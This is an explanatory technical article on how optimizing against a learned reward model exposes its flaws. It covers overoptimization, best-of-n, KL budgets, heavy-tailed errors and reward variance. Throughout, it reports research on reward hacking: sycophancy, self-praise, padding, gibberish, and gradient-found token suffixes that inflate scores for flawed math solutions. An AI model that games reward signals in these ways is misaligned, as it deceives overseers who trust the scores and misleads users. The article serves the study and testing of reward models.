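# What the outputs of optimization can and cannot show about flaws in a reward model

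## What does it mean to test a reward model by optimizing against it?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read everything a language model writes during training. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure behind chat assistants since InstructGPT. It can also pick the best of several answers. A language model prompted to grade responses, usually called an LLM judge, is also a reward model when its grades serve as the reward.

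Reward models make mistakes, and some persist. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence despite earlier work on all three. One way to look for such flaws is to search for responses that the reward model scores highly and then read them. If those responses are padded, flattering or gibberish, it is natural to suspect a flaw in the reward model.

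### From preferences to a score

Human raters seldom write the scores themselves. They see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the standard link between picks and numbers, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

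Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%. Fitting the model means choosing the function $r$ that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the pairs. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores, and adding ten points to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged.

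An example in the survey shows how a reward model can acquire a flaw. When asked who the South African president is, one system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more hedged. A reward model that scores correctness and one that scores length would fit this preference equally well. Only other pairs, in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, can distinguish between them. If the data contain too few such pairs, the fitted model may learn a shortcut feature, such as length or self-praise, that raises the score without raising quality. Shortcut features are the most common kind of flaw. More generally, a flaw is any feature or region of responses that the reward model scores higher than the true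 reward warrants, where the true reward is the quality the model was meant to measure.

### What optimization does to the errors

The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The starting policy is the version that training or search begins from.

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error. On responses like those in the preference data, the errors may be small and roughly cancel. But an optimizer selects for high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Liu and colleagues conclude that average accuracy on the recorded comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour after optimization, because the optimized policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in those comparisons.

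Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it was trained for, whereas an over-optimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score didn't quite match the intended goal. His example of the sycophancy that can result is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

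The usual measure of how far optimization has gone is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the optimized and original policies is zero when they agree, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If optimization removes outputs that held half of the original probability and scales up the rest in proportion, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines.

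More preference data moves the trouble further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a stylized model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

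where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this ceiling, and each doubling of the data extends the useful budget by only about 0.7 nats. The square-root-logarithmic form also fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, with an R² between 97% and 99%.

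Some of the shortfall would occur even without any pattern in the errors. Suppose the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward. If the variances are equal, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. But the average true reward would never fall as the score rises. In their experiments it did fall, so either the noise was different or the proxies had errors that optimization could exploit systematically.

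### Four ways to search

Best-of-n needs no training. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response is the output. The divergence from the starting policy depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. A thousand samples give about 6 nats, and the 60,000 samples in Gao and colleagues' largest run give about 10. They describe best-of-n as searching "very locally" around the starting policy, and every response it returns is one that the unmodified starting policy generated.

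Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high scorers become more probable, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each adjustment. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response with others to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

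$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

with $\tau$ as the price of moving away from the start. Each round builds on the last, so small changes accumulate: without a penalty, Gao and colleagues saw the divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Usually the aim is a better assistant, and flaws come to light as damage. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with the flaws as its target, in which a policy earns reward for responses that score highly on one reward model and on which a set of reward models is uncertain. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) goes further from ordinary text by translating the policy's output tokens into other tokens before scoring, which lets the same kind of training explore strings that no fluent writer would produce.

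Gradient-based token search requires access to the reward model's weights, because it differentiates the score with respect to the input to find the change that would raise the score fastest. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) applied this search to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The search added a block of up to 100 adjustable tokens to flawed solutions. It started each token as a blend of the whole vocabulary and gradually forced it to become a single real token. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the average score of the flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The resulting strings were mostly connectives, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting tokens.

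A language model can also do the searching. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses one to read sampled responses with their scores and propose features that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite responses to make pairs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the proposed feature. A proposal is promising if adding the feature raises the average score while a separate LLM judge prefers the version without it. A language model then writes variations of the best proposals, and the proposals that remain are checked on fresh prompts. This search returns a sentence describing a feature, while the other three return text that scored well.

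### Two inferences

If one of these searches produces an exploit, meaning an output or a repeatable pattern of output that gains score through a flaw, the tester will want to infer what kind of flaw it is. For example, if the outputs are full of self-praise, the tester infers that the reward model rewards self-praise. If the search ends without an exploit (a clean result), the tester will want to infer that the reward model is robust.

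Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing a program can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. A reward model has far more possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ strings of 100 tokens alone. An optimizer has an advantage over random sampling because it searches for high scores, which is where an exploitable error has to lie, but which high-scoring outputs it finds depends on its starting point and the route it takes.

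Tiwari and colleagues' token search failed to raise the score that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model gave to flawed solutions. The score dropped from 0.66 to 0.44, and they conclude that the model resists this kind of optimization. But a poor search could also end below the score it had before adding any tokens. And when they trained a policy against the Qwen model by reinforcement learning, the policy drifted towards minimal text that avoided errors by leaving out substance.

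Researchers knew of this problem before language models became the field's main focus. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the "rollout method", in which researchers judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Suppose the user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so the test reveals no flaw. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that some learned rewards in simulated control tasks passed when tested with the policy trained alongside them, but failed to train a new policy from scratch.

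Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs holds for a multiplier because arithmetic determines the right product. For a reward model, the true reward is usually unobserved, so the opinion of a person or a stronger model has to stand in for it. Even if that opinion is correct, a high score for a bad response shows only that the reward model overrated that response, not that it rewards the feature the tester noticed. Self-praise, for example, may already have been common in the starting policy's responses, or it may have appeared alongside another feature that earned the points. Noise alone is also enough to make the top scorer out of a thousand responses look better than it is.

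Bad behaviour may also be caused by the optimizer. Gleave and colleagues point out that the rollout method can wrongly blame a learned reward that matches the user's preferences when the training algorithm has failed to optimize it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also notes that after a failed rollout, it is often unclear whether the reward or the reinforcement learning went wrong.

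### A toy example

Suppose a reward model gives extra score for three shortcut features, which are bold headings, self-praise at the end of a response, and triple spaces between words. None of these adds to the true reward. The starting policy uses bold headings in 30% of its responses, closes with self-praise in 1 of 1,000, and puts triple spaces between words in 1 of $10^{12}$. These are the features' prior rates, their probabilities before any optimization. The rates are invented, but Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model gives extra score to bold text and, on some topics, to triple spaces.

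All three flaws are the same kind of defect in the reward model, and a complete list of its defects would include them all. They differ in what a tester can learn about them from optimized outputs alone. Bold headings will appear whatever the optimizer does, so seeing them proves little. Triple spaces may never appear in a search that relies on the policy's own samples, but their absence would not establish that they are harmless. Wang and colleagues concede that a policy may never learn a bias whose text is very far from what it initially writes, but say it is hard to predict if or when such a bias will emerge during optimization.

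## Which flaws can an optimizer reach?

A search that only samples can find an exploit only if the starting policy happens to write it. Let $p$ be the exploit's prior rate. One sample lacks the exploit with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one of them contains it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 1,000 samples, the self-praise from the toy example ($p=1/1{,}000$) has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Bold headings are almost certain to appear, while triple spaces ($p=10^{-12}$) have a chance of about $10^{-9}$. For a 95% chance of seeing an exploit, a tester needs about $3/p$ samples, which is 3,000 for self-praise and three trillion for triple spaces.

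A language model gives every permitted string some probability, because the softmax function that computes its next-token probabilities never returns exactly zero. But as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, many correct solutions to reasoning problems are so unlikely that finite sampling will not produce them. They count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. The same convention suits flaws, so whether a flaw is reachable always depends on the sampling budget.

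An exploit can also appear among the samples without being the response that best-of-n returns, so a tester who reads only that response may miss a flaw that raises the score slightly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n returns a given response with probability $F^n-F_-^n$, where $F$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than this response and $F_-$ is the share that score strictly lower. The formula can be applied to the self-praising responses as one block with probability 0.001. If they outscore everything else, then $F=1$ and $F_-=0.999$, and the chance that best-of-n returns one of them from 1,000 samples is again 63%. If another 1% of responses score higher still, then $F=0.99$ and $F_-=0.989$, and the chance drops to about 1 in 36,000, although the samples contain self-praise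 as often as before. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping all the scored samples and comparing those that have the feature with those that lack it.

### What a divergence budget permits

A small KL divergence limits how common rare flaws can become, but the limit is loose enough that they may not stay rare.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the best-of-n divergence given earlier, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, assuming that scores vary continuously. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log n+(n-1)\log u$ over the responses it selects. The average of $\log u$ over those responses is $-1/n$, which gives the formula.

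Real responses are discrete, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula then gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a policy has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, best-of-n with many samples returns the better one almost every time. Its divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. The formula is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. At $n=1{,}000$, this condition requires every response to have a probability far below one in a million. The formula can be badly wrong for one-word answers, but long answers should usually meet the condition, and Gui and colleagues consider the formula almost exact in practice.

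To see what a divergence of $K$ nats allows, sort all responses into those with the exploit and those without, and suppose that optimization raises the exploit's share from $p$ to $q$. Merging responses into groups can only lower the divergence between two policies. Any policy within $K$ nats of the start must therefore satisfy

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K.$$

The left side is the smallest divergence a policy can have if a share $q$ of its responses contain the exploit. A policy reaches this minimum by scaling up the probabilities of all exploiting responses by one common factor and scaling down those of all other responses by another. If every response contains the exploit, the minimum is $\log(1/p)$, which is 1.2 nats for bold headings, 6.9 for self-praise and 27.6 for triple spaces.

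A budget of 10 nats is thus enough for self-praise in every response, and for triple spaces in about 39% of them. Yet the chance that any of a million samples from the starting policy contains triple spaces is only about $10^{-6}$. Best-of-n with a million samples can therefore have a divergence of 12.8 nats, well over the budget, and still almost certainly miss an exploit that the budget permits.

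A KL penalty doesn't rule out such a policy either. With a price $\tau$ per nat, the policy that best balances reward against divergence is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

If an exploit adds $b$ points to the reward and changes nothing else, this optimum multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{b/\tau}$. At $\tau=0.1$, a 2.8-point bonus for triple spaces would make them appear in more than half of all responses.

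*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates optima of this kind for a small set of outputs and varies where the flaw lies. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at the start. If the policy can take any distribution, optimizing this proxy first raises the true reward to about 0.67, and stronger optimization then lowers it to 0.40. If the policy is restricted to a family that cannot move as freely, the true reward ends at 0.60. Another proxy has its largest error on an output that is already common, and the restricted family then reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 with a true reward of only 0.04. Keeping an optimizer close to its starting policy therefore protects against flaws in outputs that the policy rarely produces, but does little about flaws in outputs it already produces often.

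### Why training may never find the exploit

These optima come from calculation with the full distribution. Reinforcement learning has to find its way from samples. In its simplest form, it estimates the direction of improvement from $n$ sampled responses as

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x,y_i)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\bar r$ for a baseline such as the average score. Each term pushes the probability of a sampled response up if it beat the baseline and down if it did not. A response that never appears in a batch contributes no term, however high the reward model would have scored it. PPO and GRPO use more elaborate versions of this estimate, but they too depend on sampled responses. (The spread of scores matters as well, since the terms vanish if all the samples score the same.)

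Computing the gradient exactly would hardly help an optimizer reach a rare exploit. If a policy has a separate parameter for each response $y$, and the response's probability is proportional to the parameter's exponential, then the derivative of the average reward with respect to that parameter is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward. For an exploit with probability $10^{-12}$ and an advantage of three points, this is $3\times10^{-12}$. Self-praise with the same advantage has a derivative a billion times larger because it is a billion times more probable.

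*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes methods such as PPO as relying on passive exploration. These methods don't seek novelty, so they find a high-scoring response only by sampling it by chance. How long that takes depends on how much more probable the response is under the optimal policy than under the starting policy. The paper focuses on useful discoveries, such as new proofs, but the same argument means that a reward model can have a very large error that training never reveals.

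### Paths made of small steps

That calculation uses separate parameters for different responses, but a language model produces all its responses with the same weights, so reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others like it. If training favours responses with one triple space, responses with two may become more common, and a later batch may contain some.

Suppose a response with triple spaces throughout is the last of four stages, each occurring in 1 of every 1,000 responses that have reached the stage before. Its prior rate is then $(1/1{,}000)^4=10^{-12}$, as in the toy example. If each stage also scores higher than the last, training can make the first stage common, find the second among the responses that now show the first, and so on. At each point, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing the next stage. A few thousand samples, plus whatever training needs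 to make each stage common, could find a response that would take about a trillion samples to find directly.

A stepwise path to an exploit fails if one of the stages lowers the score, or if the reward model gives no reward until the whole pattern is in place. So two exploits with the same prior rate can differ greatly in how easy they are to reach, depending on whether the reward model scores the intermediate responses above their alternatives. Best-of-n cannot follow such a path, because it draws every sample from the unchanged starting policy.

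*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, was trained to produce a target string that it was very unlikely to write. Training failed when only the exact string earned a reward, but succeeded when the reward depended on the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. On reasoning problems, a reward that grew exponentially with each correct step raised the rate of exact matches to over 90%. The experimenters wanted these behaviours, but the update rule works the same way when a response does not deserve its reward. Since a reward model returns a graded score for any text, half-formed exploits may well earn partial credit, though a tester would have to check this for each flaw.

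Foster and colleagues prove a related result about searches that explore within a response. Under additional assumptions about the structure of the problem, such a search needs the starting policy to give reasonable probability to good continuations at each token, but not to the complete response. For example, twelve tokens with a probability of 1/10 each make a string with a probability of only $10^{-12}$.

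An optimizer that goes a long time without progress may still be able to reach higher reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training on families of synthetic programming problems that the pretrained models had failed every time in a large number of attempts. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. One possible explanation is that the models' chance of success was too small for the initial test to detect but large enough for a much longer training run to find a few successes and reinforce them.

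Such discoveries seem to be uncommon, at least for correct answers. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a response if its answer passes an automatic check. Each model got from about a thousand to more than 16,000 attempts per question. In six comparisons between models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the original model had not. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. Training had mostly made the model much more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

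One trained model in the study, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model did solve. On a leg-counting task, a related model did better than the base model with one attempt (28% to 4%) but worse with 1,024 attempts (30% to 40%).

If exploits behave like solutions, a few thousand samples from the starting policy would also contain most of the exploits that training reveals, and training may make others harder to find as the policy concentrates on what already works. But the comparison is imperfect because the checks gave all-or-nothing rewards, which offer few intermediate steps, while a reward model's graded scores may offer many. Training against a reward model could therefore uncover a larger share of exploits that were originally rare.

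### When errors have heavy tails

So far, each exploit has had a fixed bonus. The accounting changes if rarer outputs can have ever larger errors.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas the normal distribution has light tails.

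Their central theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. In that case, for any target $M$, however large, and any budget $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a divergence from the starting policy below $\varepsilon$.

The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of outputs that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, while keeping their relative proportions. Each of these outputs scores more than $t$ points, so together they add roughly $c$ points or more to the average. The divergence is about $q\log(q/p)$ for small $q$, by the formula for an exploit's share, where $q=c/t$ and $p$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. As $t$ grows, $q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but under a heavy tail $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero.

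For example, suppose scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and let $c=10$. With a threshold of 10,000, the new policy writes an extreme output once in 1,000 responses instead of once in $10^{12}$. This raises the average score by about ten points or more, and the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, so that scores exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the construction would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

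The extreme outputs are so rare that they hardly affect the average true reward, provided that the true reward has light tails. Proxy reward can thus grow without limit while the policy stays close to the starting policy in KL divergence and earns almost the same true reward. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without limit.

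The central theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. In the numerical example, the starting policy crosses the threshold once in $10^{12}$ responses, so an optimizer that learns from samples would need rewards on more common responses to lead it there. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and they think reward and divergence would more likely both grow.

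Kwa and colleagues did produce the effect in a demonstration with an artificial reward. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model by PPO on the score of a reward model plus a heavy-tailed term based on how often the word "the" occurred. The KL penalty adjusted itself during training to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but contained "the" more often than usual. Later they contained it a great many times, and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. The policy could approach this exploit one word at a time, so it never had to find the complete exploit by chance. They note that capping the rewards would have prevented the collapse.

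Best-of-n is less exposed, because it cannot raise the probability of any output by more than a factor of $n$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that when a reward's tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, up to a scale factor, the expected reward of best-of-n grows no faster than on the order of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This rules out the most severe form of the problem. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples and independent errors. The selected output's true reward kept rising when the errors were normal, but generally rose and then declined when they came from a lognormal or Student's t distribution, both of which have tails too heavy for the logarithmic bound.

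### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

Kwa and colleagues judged the shape of the tails by comparing the sorted scores with those expected from a normal and an exponential distribution. They also used the Hill estimator, which estimates the weight of a tail from the largest observations and should settle at a stable value if the tail is heavy. Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's text did too, and their Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier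 that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

Sampling gives little evidence about extreme outputs, so the study also ran a gradient-based token search against Starling for 1,000 iterations. The best input scored about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this input in 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points of average reward. Best-of-n with about 1.7 million samples would produce the same divergence. The search found a real exploit, but its score was too modest to justify the divergence needed to produce such an improbable input.

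Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are consistent with light-tailed error, but they say they cannot rule out heavier tails, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences. The detection formula gives a probability of about $1.6\times10^{-8}$ that a sample of 16,000 responses would contain the triple-space exploit, so a curve fitted to the observed scores extrapolates into a region with no sampled responses. Sampling random tokens doesn't cover that region either, because random tokens are almost never fluent. The token search does reach inputs beyond what the policy writes, but it maximized reward alone. Under a KL penalty, a dangerous exploit needs a high reward relative to its improbability, and an input with a slightly lower score and a log-probability of −30 would have been far more useful to a policy than what the search found.

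The Llama sequences also began with five random tokens instead of a user's question. The plots pool all the sequences, so an individual prompt could have a very different tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail's shape separately for each prompt, using a method modelled on the Hill estimator.

Even perfect knowledge of the scores would leave a further gap, because the theory is about the tail of the error and the experiments measured the tail of the score, which is the sum of error and true reward. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error. But a light-tailed error guarantees good outcomes only if it is also independent of the true reward, and they think that in practice it is not. They use this dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline even though reward models appear to have light tails.

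*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how dependence can do this with nothing heavier than normal distributions. Suppose that correct answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have scores with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

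$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means are two points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.75, it happens at about 35. The formula is an approximation for large $n$, so the lower figure is rough, but a small change in spread clearly has a large effect on the number of samples needed. A test for heavy tails would be negative in both cases.

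Tail heaviness also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing every score with its exponential turns a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed lognormal one. Best-of-n would still return the same responses because the ranking is unchanged, but training with a KL penalty could behave very differently. *Whether or Where?* (2026) avoids this dependence on scale by measuring how true quality varies with a response's rank by score. This method requires someone to label the true quality of the responses, whereas plotting the scores does not.

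## How does the starting policy change which flaws appear?

A reward model has the same flaws whichever policy a tester trains against it, but different flaws show up in the outputs because policies differ in what they write before training and in how they change during it. This is hard to see in ordinary training runs because, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the effect of a reward is mixed up with the effects of the learning algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that hold the reward fixed and change the policy.

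### Flat objectives

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, link the speed of training to the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses, it equals

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

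The reward variance is high if the responses the policy is likely to generate get clearly different scores. It depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the same reward model can produce high variance under one policy and almost none under another.

If a feature adds one point to the score and occurs in a share $p$ of responses, and all responses otherwise score the same, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$. In the toy example, this is 0.21 for bold headings, about 0.001 for self-praise and $10^{-12}$ for triple spaces. If every response had the feature, the variance would be zero, because the extra point would give no response an advantage.

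The main theorem assumes that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. If $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, then raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least on the order of $V^{-1/3}$. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. Earlier work showed that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly as the policy changes.

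If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. In the toy example, the minimum is about 6 times longer for self-praise than for bold headings, and about 6,000 times longer for triple spaces. The actual delay can be much longer. If each response has its own parameter, the time for a rare exploit to become common grows roughly as $1/p$.

A second theorem shows how much the starting policy can matter. Suppose one reward model gives the same low score to every response except A, and another gives the same low score to every response except B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B trains quickly with the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long with the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never writes A. In the proof, A and B are good responses, but training speed depends on the reward model's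 scores, not on whether the responses are good, so the argument also applies if A and B are exploits.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary language models, with gradients estimated from samples. They trained Pythia-2.8B against several rewards on a common scale and found a correlation of 0.98 between the initial reward variance and the rise in the training reward after one epoch. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies against four public reward models, and the one that raised the true reward most varied with the starting policy. These real reward models did not differ as neatly as the ones in the proof. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance under every policy and produced the largest rise in its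 own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it.

If the score hardly rises during a run and the responses hardly change, the reward model may have no flaw that optimization can reach from this starting policy, or its scores may barely differ between the responses this policy writes. A tester can check for the second possibility before training by sampling several responses per prompt and computing the variance of their scores. The scores need a common scale first, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

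However, a clean result is not much safer to trust when the variance is high. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1 because some responses really are better than others. A one-point bonus for self-praise adds only about 0.001 to that variance. Training will move quickly towards the better responses, and the tester will see the score rise substantially, even though the run may have included very little self-praise.

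Researchers commonly pay little attention to the effect of the starting policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models by pairing each with the same small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so that any gains come from the reward model and not from the policy's abilities. This is a sensible control, but given Razin and colleagues' results, the ranking may hold only for that policy. A tester who looked for flaws this way would also miss any exploit that such a small model cannot write.

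### Reward models from another lineage

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the match between policy and reward model by training one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. The table leaves out three reward models that scored very low on their benchmark.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
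|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (9 models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2 models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.) The reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers from 16 samples, but PPO against them hardly improved the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, so differences in later training were enough to produce the gap. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO also had an effect, but a smaller one.

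These figures measure task performance, so they don't show whether the mismatched runs stalled or found exploits. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so a late collapse cannot explain the gap. A flat reward could explain it, and so could early exploitation. The reward model's score would help distinguish the two, since it should barely rise in a stalled run but climb in an exploiting one.

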